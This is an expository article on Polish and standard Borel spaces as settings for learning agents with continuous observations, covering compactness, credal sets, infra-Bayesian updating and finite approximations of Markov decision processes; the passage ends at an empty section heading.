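# Polish and standard Borel spaces as the setting for agents with continuous observations

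## Observation spaces, histories and beliefs

In the mathematical theory of learning, an agent is a rule for choosing actions based on past observations. A theory of agents must specify what kind of set an observation comes from. Many of the basic theorems have short proofs when this set is finite, but they may need extra hypotheses when an observation can be any real number, such as a thermometer reading, and some of them fail. Mathematicians use two classes of sets for this harder case, Polish spaces and standard Borel spaces. Both belong to descriptive set theory, the study of sets with explicit descriptions, and are common in probability theory and in stochastic control, the theory of steering random systems.

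### Actions, observations and kernels

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action from a set A and then receives an observation from a set O. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses the example of a bird that can step on any of three levers. Each lever has its own fixed probability of releasing seeds and otherwise does nothing, so A has three elements and O has two. The history is the sequence of action-observation pairs so far. "History" can also mean the whole infinite sequence, which Gelb calls a destiny.

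A policy takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution over actions. An environment takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over observations. Together they determine the probability of every finite history. Suppose a bird first chooses lever 1 or lever 2 with equal probability, and lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9. The history "lever 1, no seeds" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Each further step multiplies this probability by one factor from the policy and one from the environment.

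To compare policies, one also needs a number for each history. Gelb gives each observation a loss L between 0 and 1 and discounts later losses by a factor γ below 1, so that the total loss is (1 − γ)(L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …). The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An optimal policy minimizes the expected total loss.

With a continuum of observations, a single exact reading usually has probability zero. Integrals then replace the sums, and only measurable functions have integrals. A sigma-algebra on a set is a collection of subsets, closed under complements and countable unions, whose members are the events that can have probabilities. A function is measurable if, for every event in its target, the set of points it maps into that event is an event in its source. A kernel from X to Y assigns to each point x in X a probability distribution q(·|x) on Y, such that q(B|x) is a measurable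 function of x for each event B. In the general theory, a policy and an environment are each a sequence of kernels, one for each time step. In the bird's case, the measurability condition holds automatically, because every function on a finite set is measurable when all subsets of that set are events.

Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, considers a controller that sees a state, acts, sees the next state, and so on forever. The distribution of the initial state, the policy's kernels and the environment's kernel are enough to determine a unique probability distribution on the space of infinite histories. Much of the theory depends on the properties of that space.

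### Distances, limits and size

A metric gives every pair of points a distance that is zero only when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The absolute difference |x − y| is a metric on the real line R. The squared difference violates the triangle inequality, because the distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. A metric determines which sets are open (those that contain a small ball around each of their points), and the collection of open sets is the topology. Different metrics can produce the same topology, and the topology alone determines which sequences converge and which functions are continuous.

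A space is separable if it has a countable dense subset, meaning a countable set with members arbitrarily close to every point. The rational numbers Q are such a subset of R. In a separable space, an agent with finite memory can round any observation to an item on a countable list, with as small an error as it likes. An uncountable discrete space is not separable. For example, if any two different real numbers are assigned distance 1, no point has another within distance 1/2, so a dense subset would have to contain every point. A less artificial example is the space of bounded infinite sequences of real numbers, where the distance between two sequences is the supremum of the absolute differences between corresponding terms. This space contains uncountably many sequences of 0s and 1s, any two of which are at distance 1, so it is not separable either.

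A metric is complete if every Cauchy sequence, one whose terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to each other, has a limit inside the space. The usual metric is complete on R but not on Q, where the Cauchy sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … has no limit because the square root of 2 is irrational. Completeness is a property of the metric and can change while the topology stays the same. For example, the open interval (0,1) is incomplete under the usual metric, because 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which lies outside the interval. But the interval can be stretched continuously onto all of R, and distances measured after the stretching form a complete metric with the same open sets.

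Compactness is the strongest of these conditions. An open cover of a space is a family of open sets that together contain every point, and the space is compact if every open cover has a finite subfamily that is also a cover. A metric space is compact exactly when every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. The closed interval [0,1] is compact, but R is not, since no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. Compactness is useful in optimisation because a continuous real-valued function on a compact space attains its maximum and minimum. Gelb uses this fact to prove that an optimal policy exists when A and O are finite.

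### Polish and standard Borel spaces

Reimann's *Lecture Notes on Descriptive Set Theory* defines a Polish space as a separable topological space whose topology comes from some complete metric. R, (0,1) and every countable discrete set are Polish. Every compact metric space is also Polish, because it is separable and complete.

Q with its usual topology is not Polish, because it is countable and has no isolated points. By a theorem in the lecture notes *We don’t know and we will never know*, a nonempty Polish space without isolated points contains a copy of the set of all infinite binary sequences, and is therefore uncountable. The incompleteness of Q's usual metric is not enough to show that Q is not Polish, since (0,1) is also incomplete in its usual metric but has a complete metric that gives the same topology.

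The Borel sets of a topological space are the sets built from open sets by repeated countable unions, countable intersections and complements. For example, Q is a Borel subset of R because it is a countable union of single points. An example of a subset of R that is not Borel is a Vitali set, which contains exactly one number between 0 and 1 from each class of real numbers, where two numbers are in the same class when their difference is rational. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a set exists, but no assignment of lengths that respects translation can give it a length.

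A standard Borel space is a set with a sigma-algebra that is the Borel sigma-algebra of some Polish topology on the set. Yu instead defines it as a Borel subset of a Polish space. The definitions agree because, for any Borel subset B of a Polish space, there is a finer Polish topology that has the same Borel sets and makes B open, and open subsets of Polish spaces are Polish.

So Q is standard Borel, even though it is not Polish in its usual topology. Every subset of Q is a countable union of points and hence Borel, so the discrete topology on Q yields the same Borel sets, and a countable discrete space is Polish. The real line with every subset declared an event is not standard Borel, because a standard Borel space has at most as many events as there are real numbers, and the line has more subsets than that.

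### Four spaces of histories

To show what each property means for an agent, we leave out actions and treat a history as an infinite sequence of observations. The history space is then O^N, where N is the set of natural numbers. Its natural topology is the product topology, in which a sequence of histories converges when the observations at each time step converge. A countable product of Polish spaces is Polish, so all four spaces below are Polish.

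When each observation is a single bit, the space of histories is {0,1}^N. Following Reimann, we can set the distance between two histories to 2^(−n), where n is the first time they differ. This space is compact. In any infinite list of histories, infinitely many agree on the first bit, infinitely many of those also agree on the second bit, and so on. Picking one history at each stage, always further down the list, gives a convergent subsequence. With discount factor γ, two histories that agree on their first n observations differ in total loss by at most γ^n, so the total loss is a continuous function of the history.

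If each observation is a natural number, such as a particle count with no upper limit, the history space N^N is still Polish but no longer compact. The histories (1,0,0,…), (2,0,0,…), (3,0,0,…), … all differ at the first step, so any two lie at distance 1 and no subsequence converges. More generally, Reimann states that for a countable discrete set of observations, the history space is compact if and only if the set is finite.

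If each reading is a number between 0 and 1, the space of histories is [0,1]^N, the Hilbert cube. This space is compact, even though uncountably many readings are possible at every step. The proof is nearly the same as for bits. Any sequence of histories has a subsequence whose first readings converge, which has a further subsequence whose second readings also converge, and so on. Picking one history from each of these subsequences, each later in the original sequence than the last, gives a subsequence that converges at every time step.

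Without bounds on the observations, the space of histories is R^N. It is Polish but not compact, because the sequence of histories (1,0,0,…), (2,0,0,…), (3,0,0,…) has no convergent subsequence, just as for counts.

The space O^N is compact exactly when O is. For a finite list of real readings, this means that the set of possible values is closed and bounded. Continuous observations can meet this condition, as with a camera that has a million pixels, each with a brightness in [0,1]. Unbounded observations cannot, even if they are whole numbers. When a single observation is infinite-dimensional, being closed and bounded is not enough. Suppose the agent receives a continuous waveform on the time interval [0,1], with values between 0 and 1, and measures the distance between two waveforms by their largest gap. The space of these waveforms is Polish but not compact, because the sequence t, t²,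 t³, … converges pointwise to a function that jumps at t = 1 and so has no convergent subsequence in the space.

All four history spaces are isomorphic as standard Borel spaces, because any two uncountable standard Borel spaces have a one-to-one correspondence that carries events to events in both directions. The difference between bounded and unbounded observations lies in the topology, so a theorem stated only in terms of events and kernels cannot depend on it.

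### Beliefs as distributions and as sets of distributions

The simplest belief about the future is a single probability distribution on the history space. Defining a limit of beliefs requires a notion of convergence, usually weak convergence, under which distributions converge if the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. For example, distributions concentrated at the points 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge weakly to the one concentrated at 1. They do not converge to it under a stricter criterion, such as convergence of the probability of every event, because each of them gives the point 1 probability zero. On R, distributions concentrated at 1, 2, 3, … have no weak limit, because the probability they give to any bounded set tends to zero.

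The set of all probability distributions on a standard Borel space is itself a standard Borel space, as Yu notes, so we can treat beliefs as points in a space of the same kind. But weak convergence is defined using continuous functions, so it has no meaning on a standard Borel space until we choose a topology.

Representing a belief by a single distribution can imply more knowledge than the agent has, so philosophers and statisticians have long used sets of distributions instead. Isaac Levi introduced the term *credal set* for a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts. The value of a bet is its worst-case expectation, which is its lowest expectation over the distributions in the set. Requiring the set to be convex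 doesn't change this value, because the expectation under a mixture of two distributions is never lower than the smaller of their two expectations.

If the bird knows only that a lever releases seeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, a bet that pays 1 for seeds has worst-case expectation 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 for no seeds has worst-case expectation 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Someone who holds both bets receives 1 whatever happens, yet the separate values add up to 0.7, because each bet has a different worst distribution. With a single distribution, the two values would add up to 1.

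The rule also affects what the bird chooses when it can take a sure 0.35 instead of the bet on seeds. A bird that spreads its credence evenly over the interval values the bet at 0.45 and takes it, but one that goes by the worst case takes the sure payment. Its maximin value, the highest worst-case expectation it can secure, is then 0.35.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents whose beliefs are sets of this kind, with some extra data attached. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed it in 2020. According to their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote the text.

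It is meant to give guarantees to an agent whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. Standard results about Bayesian agents assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a coin to show what can happen without this assumption. An observer who believes that the flips are independent, with an unknown bias, predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each long run, the observer gives probability close to 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side, so the predictions never converge.

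Kosoy and her co-authors argue that an agent in the real world is in the observer's position, because the world contains the agent and is more complex than any hypothesis the agent could compute with. The agent may still be able to learn some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", which is Diffractor and Kosoy's example. As a hypothesis, this is the credal set of all distributions on {0,1}^N under which every other bit is 0 and the remaining bits follow any pattern, however complex. If the property holds, an agent that maximises its worst-case expectation over the set does at least as well as its maximin value.

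A set of distributions does not hold enough information for an agent that has to update on what it sees. Diffractor and Kosoy show this with an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. The first, COPY, gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second, REVERSE HEADS, gives 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails; when it lands heads, it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, the choice is less clear, because COPY rewards "heads" and REVERSE HEADS rewards "tails".

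Before the toss, always saying "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up has an expected payoff of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails". But if it sees heads and conditions both environments on that fact, either answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

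The remedy is to add the value from the branch that did not happen, which is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch has weight 1/2, so saying "tails" now scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails", as in the original plan.

An inframeasure represents beliefs as a set of pairs, each consisting of a measure and a constant. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each pair as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is the constant. A pair gives a payoff function f the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the inframeasure gives f the infimum (greatest lower bound) of these values over all pairs. An inframeasure can equally be described by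 the rule that maps each f to its value. This rule is a concave functional, so the value of an equal mixture of two payoff functions is at least the average of their separate values. A credal set is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every constant is 0. On non-compact spaces, the definition also needs a condition that limits how much weight the set can place far out in the tails.

### Three settings

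There are three settings for the observation space O, each including the one before it. In the first, O is a finite set or a compact metric space such as [0,1]. Gelb assumes finite sets of actions and observations, and Aryal and colleagues built their agent, the first working implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, for problems with finitely many outcomes. The Polish setting also allows unbounded counts, real numbers and waveforms, and it keeps a topology, so continuity and weak convergence are still defined. The standard Borel setting, which Yu uses for stochastic control, keeps only events and kernels. Theorems in the wider settings have less structure to rely on.

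A continuous expected loss has a minimum on a compact space, but on other spaces an agent may have to accept a policy whose expected loss is within some small ε of the infimum. Similarly, a credal set may not contain a worst distribution. The agent's choice of action for every history must also be a measurable function, or the resulting policy has no expected loss. Optimisation can produce non-Borel sets from Borel ones, for example when a Borel set in the plane is projected onto a line. When there are uncountably many possible histories, it is also unclear whether the policies form a space on which one can take limits. It is a separate question whether these problems affect what an agent can learn, or only which proofs are available.

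## The case for staying with finite or compact observation spaces

Every physical sensor has limited range and resolution. A digital thermometer with a 12-bit converter, for instance, has 4,096 possible readings. If agents only ever receive observations of this kind, non-compact spaces require extra assumptions for generality that no agent will use. Compact spaces also allow a continuum of readings over a bounded range, so theorists can still use real-valued observations. Researchers have worked out much of infra-Bayesianism on finite or compact spaces without apparent difficulty.

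### What compactness provides

A continuous real-valued function on a compact metric space is bounded and uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for every ε there is a single δ for the whole space such that any two points within δ of each other have values within ε. Continuous functions on R can lack either property. The function f(x) = x is unbounded, while sin(x²) is bounded but oscillates faster and faster, so no single δ works everywhere. If an agent's history space is compact, every continuous loss therefore has a finite expectation under every belief, and rounding histories finely enough changes the loss by as little as one likes.

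The set of all probability distributions on a compact metric space X is compact under weak convergence, because any sequence of distributions on X has a weakly convergent subsequence. There is a countable list f₁, f₂, … of continuous functions on X whose members uniformly approximate every continuous function on X. The expectations of f₁ are bounded, so they converge along a subsequence. The expectations of f₂ converge along a further subsequence, and so on. Taking the nth distribution from the nth subsequence gives a subsequence along which the expectation of every continuous function converges. By the Riesz representation theorem, these limits are the expectations under some measure on X. Its total mass is 1 because the constant function 1 has expectation 1 under every distribution in the sequence. The result fails on R, where the distributions concentrated at 1, 2, 3, … have no weakly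 convergent subsequence.

The set of all distributions on a compact space is compact, so every closed credal set on that space is compact too. The expectation of a continuous payoff depends continuously on the distribution, so some distribution in the credal set has the lowest expectation. Without compactness, there may be no such distribution. For example, if the credal set contains all distributions on the natural numbers, counting from 1, and the payoff for the number n is 1/n, then the worst-case value is 0, but every distribution has an expectation above 0.

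Inframeasures benefit in a similar way. Only the minimal pairs in an inframeasure affect the values of payoffs. A pair is minimal if it can't be obtained from another pair in the set by adding something that never lowers any value. On a compact space, the minimal pairs all lie in some compact set exactly when their weights λ have an upper bound. On R, an upper bound isn't enough, since the distributions concentrated at 1, 2, 3, … all have weight 1 but no compact set contains them all.

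These benefits carry over to more complicated objects. If X is a compact metric space, then so are the spaces of infinite sequences from X, distributions on X, and nonempty credal sets on X, where two credal sets are close if every member of each is close to some member of the other. A theorist can therefore use the same theorems for observations, histories, beliefs about histories, and sets of those beliefs.

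The proof of one of the main theorems about infra-Bayesian learning uses compactness. A hypothesis assigns a credal set over histories to each policy. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy can achieve. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The theorem is that if the class is countable and learnable, A and O are finite, and a prior gives every hypothesis positive probability, then policies that minimise the prior-weighted average of worst-case expected losses also learn the class.

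The proof starts with the family of policies known to learn. Finitely many hypotheses account for all but ε/2 of the prior, and for γ close enough to 1 the family has small regret under all of them. The remaining hypotheses add at most ε/2 to the average regret, because losses lie between 0 and 1. The family's average regret therefore tends to 0, as does that of the optimal policies, which do at least as well on average. Each hypothesis has a fixed positive weight in the average, so the optimal policies' regret under each one also tends to 0. The argument uses compactness only to guarantee that optimal policies exist. Policies whose average loss is within some margin of the infimum would work equally well if the margin shrank to 0 as γ approached 1, so the conclusion depends on compactness less than it appears to in the standard proof.

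### What infra-Bayesian researchers have assumed

The basic theory of inframeasures, which dates from August 2020, is set in a compact metric space. This already covers infinite bit strings, the unit interval and the surface of a sphere. An extension to complete metric spaces looked possible but considerably harder. Later that year, Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor made the extension in *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, defining infradistributions over non-compact spaces. (An infradistribution is an inframeasure scaled so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1.) Infra-Bayesian researchers have been able to work with Polish spaces since then.

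Much of the later work did not need general Polish spaces. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use finite sets to develop a decision theory for agents that reason about which computations the physical universe executes. A later attempt to build a logic out of infra-Bayesian beliefs uses compact Polish spaces, and its worked examples have finitely many actions and observations. The 2025 exposition of the learnability theorem defines credal sets on compact metric spaces, then takes the action set A and the observation set O to be finite.

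The attempt at a logic also shows that compactness does not solve every problem. In this logic, "and" corresponds to the intersection of two sets of beliefs, and one obstacle to the full version was that intersection is not continuous. For example, the hypotheses "heads has probability 1/2 + 1/n" and "heads has probability 1/2" contradict each other for every n. But the first converges to the second as n grows, and the second does not contradict itself. This difficulty arises even with the two outcomes of a coin, so no restriction on the observation space would remove it.

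The preference for finite or compact spaces is weaker evidence than it may seem, because researchers often choose the setting with the shortest proofs. It shows that people can state and study much of the theory without unbounded observations, but not whether the same results would hold with them.

### An implementation with finitely many outcomes

Finite sets also make computation possible. An infradistribution contains infinitely many pairs, but Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of the set of minimal pairs, as one can store a polygon by its vertices. Updating on an observation is linear and creates no new corners, so an agent that starts with a finite list can keep a finite list. With a continuum of outcomes, a credal set can have infinitely many corners, and the agent would need to approximate it.

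Their main learning experiment is a bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky, and it maximises its worst-case expected reward over the two kinds of world. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky.

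When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward got identical results. When this agent instead started with a 1% prior for risky worlds, its median regret rose to 609.6 and its catastrophe rate to 65%. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, reduced the median only to 595.2.

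When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse than the other agents. Its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with a correct prior. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent almost never pulled the better arm because it kept guarding against a trap that was usually absent.

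Two simpler tests involved no learning about the environment. In the first, one arm's success probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other's anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over these ranges would choose the same arm. The second test was Newcomb's problem, in which an open box contains 1 unit of money and a predictor puts 10 units in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. Leaving the open box is optimal when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent did so.

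The differences between the agents come from their priors and the worst-case rule, not from the size of the observation space. A supporter of finite spaces can fairly argue that the characteristic behaviour of infra-Bayesian agents, including its drawbacks, already appears with a handful of outcomes. But these problems are very small, with two possible actions and no state carried from one step to the next. Aryal and colleagues list continuous state spaces among the open problems.

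### Finite approximations of continuous problems

A sensor that rounds its readings may be measuring a continuous quantity, so an agent could lose something by treating the rounded value as the truth. For a single payoff on a compact space, this loss is easy to bound. If rounding moves each history by less than δ, and the payoff varies by at most ε over such distances, then rounding changes the expected payoff by at most ε under every distribution. It therefore changes the worst-case expectation over any credal set by at most ε.

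An agent that acts on rounded observations may also choose different actions, and its errors can build up over time. Results from stochastic control bound the resulting loss in performance for Markov decision processes. There, the agent sees the current state, takes an action and incurs a penalty, and the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, begin with compact state and action spaces. They choose a finite grid of states and assign every state to its nearest grid point, which divides the space into cells. For each action, they average the costs and transition distributions over the states in each cell. Standard algorithms can solve the resulting finite decision process, and the agent applies the solution to the original process by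 treating each state as its grid point.

If the cost is continuous and the next-state distribution is weakly continuous in the state and action, the discounted cost of this policy converges to the optimal cost, uniformly over starting states, as the grid becomes finer. The proof uses compactness to ensure that a finite grid can come within any given distance of every state, and that the optimal cost is uniformly continuous in the starting state and so nearly constant on small cells.

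The continuity conditions are necessary for a result this strong. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent incurs a loss of 1 unless its action correctly indicates whether the state is above 1/√2. If the cells have rational endpoints, then however fine the grid, one cell contains states on both sides of the threshold, and the policy is wrong for some of them.

Stronger assumptions also give a rate. Suppose the state space is a compact subset of d-dimensional Euclidean space, and the cost changes by at most a constant times the distance between states. Suppose also that the next-state distribution satisfies the same kind of bound in the Wasserstein distance, which is the largest difference in expectation over functions whose slope is at most 1. If the constant in this second bound times the discount factor is below 1, then using n grid points adds at most a constant times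 n^(−1/d) to the cost. Saldi and colleagues show that for a large class of problems no method can improve on this order.

For a thermometer, using ten times as many cells reduces the bound to a tenth, but in ten dimensions the same improvement takes ten billion times as many. A camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel has about 10^2,408,240 possible images. Its observation space is finite, so every theorem about finite spaces applies, but a bound that depends on the number of images is useless in practice. Any useful guarantee for such an agent has to come from some other structure in the problem, which a continuous model might have too.

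Saldi and colleagues also treat unbounded state spaces that are locally compact, meaning that every point has a compact neighbourhood. This includes R but not the space of continuous waveforms. They choose a growing sequence of compact sets and replace everything outside the current one with a single artificial state. The resulting policies still converge to the optimum, uniformly over any fixed compact set of starting states, if discounting shrinks costs faster than they can grow. Specifically, there must be a function w of the state such that the cost is at most a constant times w, and the expected value of w at the next step is at most α times its present value, where α times the discount factor is below 1. An environment that depends on the whole past fits this framework if the state is the finite history so far, because finite histories of real-valued observations also form a locally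 compact space.

This result gave no convergence rate. Ten years later, *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (Biçer, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) supplied one for unbounded subsets of d-dimensional space. The paper assumes that costs are bounded, and that the cost and the transition probabilities vary at a limited rate with the state. It also assumes that the process tends to drift back when it is far out: if ‖x‖ is the size of the state, the expected value of ‖x‖^m at the next step must be less than (1 − α)‖x‖^m + b, for some positive α and constant b. With M cells, the error in the estimated optimal cost is then at most a constant times M^(−(1 − 1/m)/d).

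The factor 1 − 1/m makes the bound shrink more slowly on an unbounded space as cells are added. In one dimension with m = 2, reducing the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cells, rather than ten times as many on a compact space. With m = 4 it takes about 22 times as many, and as m grows the rate approaches the compact one.

A planner can decide how to weight the states within a cell, but for an agent that has to learn the process, the weights depend on which states it visits while exploring. Quantised Q-learning estimates the long-run cost of each action in each cell from experience. Biçer and colleagues show that the error for this method still tends to zero under the same kind of drift conditions.

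These theorems support the view that finite models are enough for many continuous problems. But they concern a single transition kernel, while an infra-Bayesian agent faces a set of possible environments. Their guarantees for the finite approximation also require first defining a continuous model and knowing that it behaves well far from the origin.

### Adding points at infinity

Another way to handle an unbounded space is to enlarge it until it is compact. A compactification of X is a compact space that contains X, with its original topology, as a dense subset. The simplest compactification of the natural numbers adds a single point ∞. The distance between m and n becomes |1/m − 1/n|, with 1/∞ taken as 0, so the sequence 1, 2, 3, … converges to ∞. If δₙ is the distribution concentrated at n, then δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … converges weakly to δ_∞. Once the earlier credal set of all distributions on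 the natural numbers includes its limits, it has a worst distribution for the payoff 1/n, which is δ_∞, with expectation 0.

We can extend the real line to [−∞, ∞] in the same way, but some continuous payoffs on the line have no continuous extension. A continuous function on [−∞, ∞] must have a limit at each end, and sin x has none. It equals 0 at 2π, 4π, 6π, … and 1 at 2π + π/2, 4π + π/2, 6π + π/2, …, though both sequences converge to ∞.

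A larger compactification solves this problem. It maps each real x to the point (x/(1 + |x|), sin x) in the square [−1,1] × [−1,1]. The image is a curve that oscillates faster and faster towards the left and right sides of the square, and its closure includes all of both sides. Each end of the line has an interval of ideal points, one for every value that sin x can approach, and the height of a point in the square is a continuous extension of sin x. But cos x still has no continuous extension, because it can be close to 1 or to −1 when sin x is close to 0.

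With more coordinates, cos x and any countable list of bounded continuous functions also extend continuously to the compactification, which is still metrizable. The same method works for every Polish space, so an agent with countably many bounded continuous payoffs to evaluate can always use a compact metric space to which they all extend. However, when the original space is not compact, no single metrizable compactification works for every bounded continuous function. The Stone–Čech compactification does, but it is not metrizable, and arguments that rely on sequences no longer work in general.

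The ideal points also affect what an agent can believe. Suppose it knows that a particle count is finite but nothing about how large it is. The natural credal set contains every distribution on the natural numbers. This set is not closed on the enlarged space, because δ_∞ is a limit of its members, so closing it adds a distribution under which the count is certainly infinite. If the worst case is δ_∞ and the agent then observes a count of 7, it has to update δ_∞ on an event of probability zero.

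Some hypotheses prevent a limit of distributions from giving ∞ positive probability. For example, if the average count is at most 10 under every distribution, the probability of a count above k is at most 10/k, which goes to 0 as k grows. The growth condition of Saldi and colleagues similarly limits the effect of their artificial state by making the region it replaces matter less and less.

Requiring observation spaces to be compact rules out the natural numbers and the real line, and with them standard models such as Poisson counts and Gaussian noise, unless one truncates the model or adds ideal points. Truncation requires an estimate of what happens beyond the cut-off, and adding ideal points requires a reason to assign them zero probability. In both cases, the usual solution is to assume a bound on the tails, which is the same kind of assumption that theorems on non-compact spaces require.

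## The case for Polish spaces and what separability and completeness each provide

In December 2020, Kosoy and Diffractor extended infra-Bayesianism beyond compact spaces. The obvious gain was that an agent could have beliefs about an unlimited particle count or Gaussian noise without truncation or ideal points. Countable products of Polish spaces are also Polish, as are spaces of probability distributions on them under weak convergence, so a theory of agents can use the same class of spaces for infinite histories and for beliefs about beliefs.

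Compact metric spaces also have these two closure properties, so the properties are a weak reason to drop compactness. Open subsets give a better reason, because every open subset of a Polish space is Polish, but an open subset of a compact space is usually not compact. Kosoy and Diffractor needed open subsets because an agent that updates on an observation often ends up with one.

### Updating on an open set

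Suppose a lever releases seeds with an unknown probability x, so the bird's hypotheses form the compact space X = [0,1]. The bird pulls the lever once and gets seeds. The likelihood function L gives the probability of this observation under each hypothesis, so L(x) = x. The observation rules out only x = 0, which leaves the interval (0,1]. This set, the support of L, is open as a subset of [0,1], because every positive number has a neighbourhood that avoids 0. It is not compact, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0, which is outside the set.

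To value a payoff f after the observation, an infra-Bayesian agent combines it with a function g that gives the payoff where the observation did not happen. The combined payoff is L(x)f(x) + (1 − L(x))g(x). If h is the rule that gives the inframeasure's value for each payoff, the updated value of f is

[h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

The subtraction and division only ensure that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 keep their values. When h is the expectation under a single distribution, g cancels and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. For example, a uniform prior on [0,1] becomes the density 2x.

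In the compact version of the theory, the space after the update also had to be compact, so the agent kept the closure of the support. Here the closure is [0,1], which puts the refuted hypothesis x = 0 back and allows only payoffs that are continuous there. On Polish spaces, the agent can keep (0,1] itself, provided some complete metric gives it the right topology. The usual metric does not work, because 1/n is a Cauchy sequence whose limit is missing. Kosoy and Diffractor start from a complete metric d on X in which no distance exceeds 1, and define

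d_L(x, y) = d(x, y) · min(1/L(x), 1/L(y)) + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|.

For L(x) = x, this is |x − y|/max(x, y) + |1/x − 1/y|. The distance between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) is 1/(n + 1) + 1, which is always greater than 1, so the sequence 1/n is no longer Cauchy.

The same reasoning works for any continuous likelihood. Since 1/L is at least 1, d_L is never smaller than d, so a Cauchy sequence for d_L converges in X. If L were 0 at the limit, 1/L would grow without bound along the sequence, and the second term of d_L would prevent the sequence from being Cauchy. So the limit lies in the support. The topology does not change, because 1/L is continuous on the support and any sequence that converges there under d also converges under d_L.

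After the update, more payoffs have a value. For example, sin(1/x) is bounded and continuous on (0,1], but it oscillates between −1 and 1 as x approaches 0, so no value at 0 makes it continuous on [0,1]. It is still admissible after the update because the combined payoff is x sin(1/x) + (1 − x)g(x), whose first term is at most x in absolute value. The combined payoff therefore tends to g(0) as x approaches 0, so it extends to a continuous function on [0,1], and the original inframeasure gives it a value.

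Conditioning can produce such payoffs even from hypotheses whose probabilities are continuous. Suppose that for x above 0 the lever releases sunflower seeds with probability x(1 + sin(1/x))/2 and millet with probability x(1 − sin(1/x))/2, and that for x = 0 it releases nothing. Both probabilities are continuous in x, even at 0. If the bird hears seeds drop but has not yet seen them, the probability that they are sunflower seeds is (1 + sin(1/x))/2, which has no limit as x approaches 0. Kosoy and Diffractor found the same behaviour in their version of conditional probability, because conditional beliefs can vary wildly where the condition is very unlikely.

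Adding ideal points at 0 would handle this payoff, but, as on the real line, no single metrizable compactification handles every bounded continuous payoff, whereas (0,1] itself allows them all. The lack of compactness also does little harm here. The update multiplies each measure by x, so the weight on (0,δ) is at most δ times the original weight, and for small δ the compact interval [δ,1] carries nearly all of the belief. Kosoy and Diffractor require every infradistribution on a Polish space to have a property of this kind, called compact almost-support.

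### What separability provides

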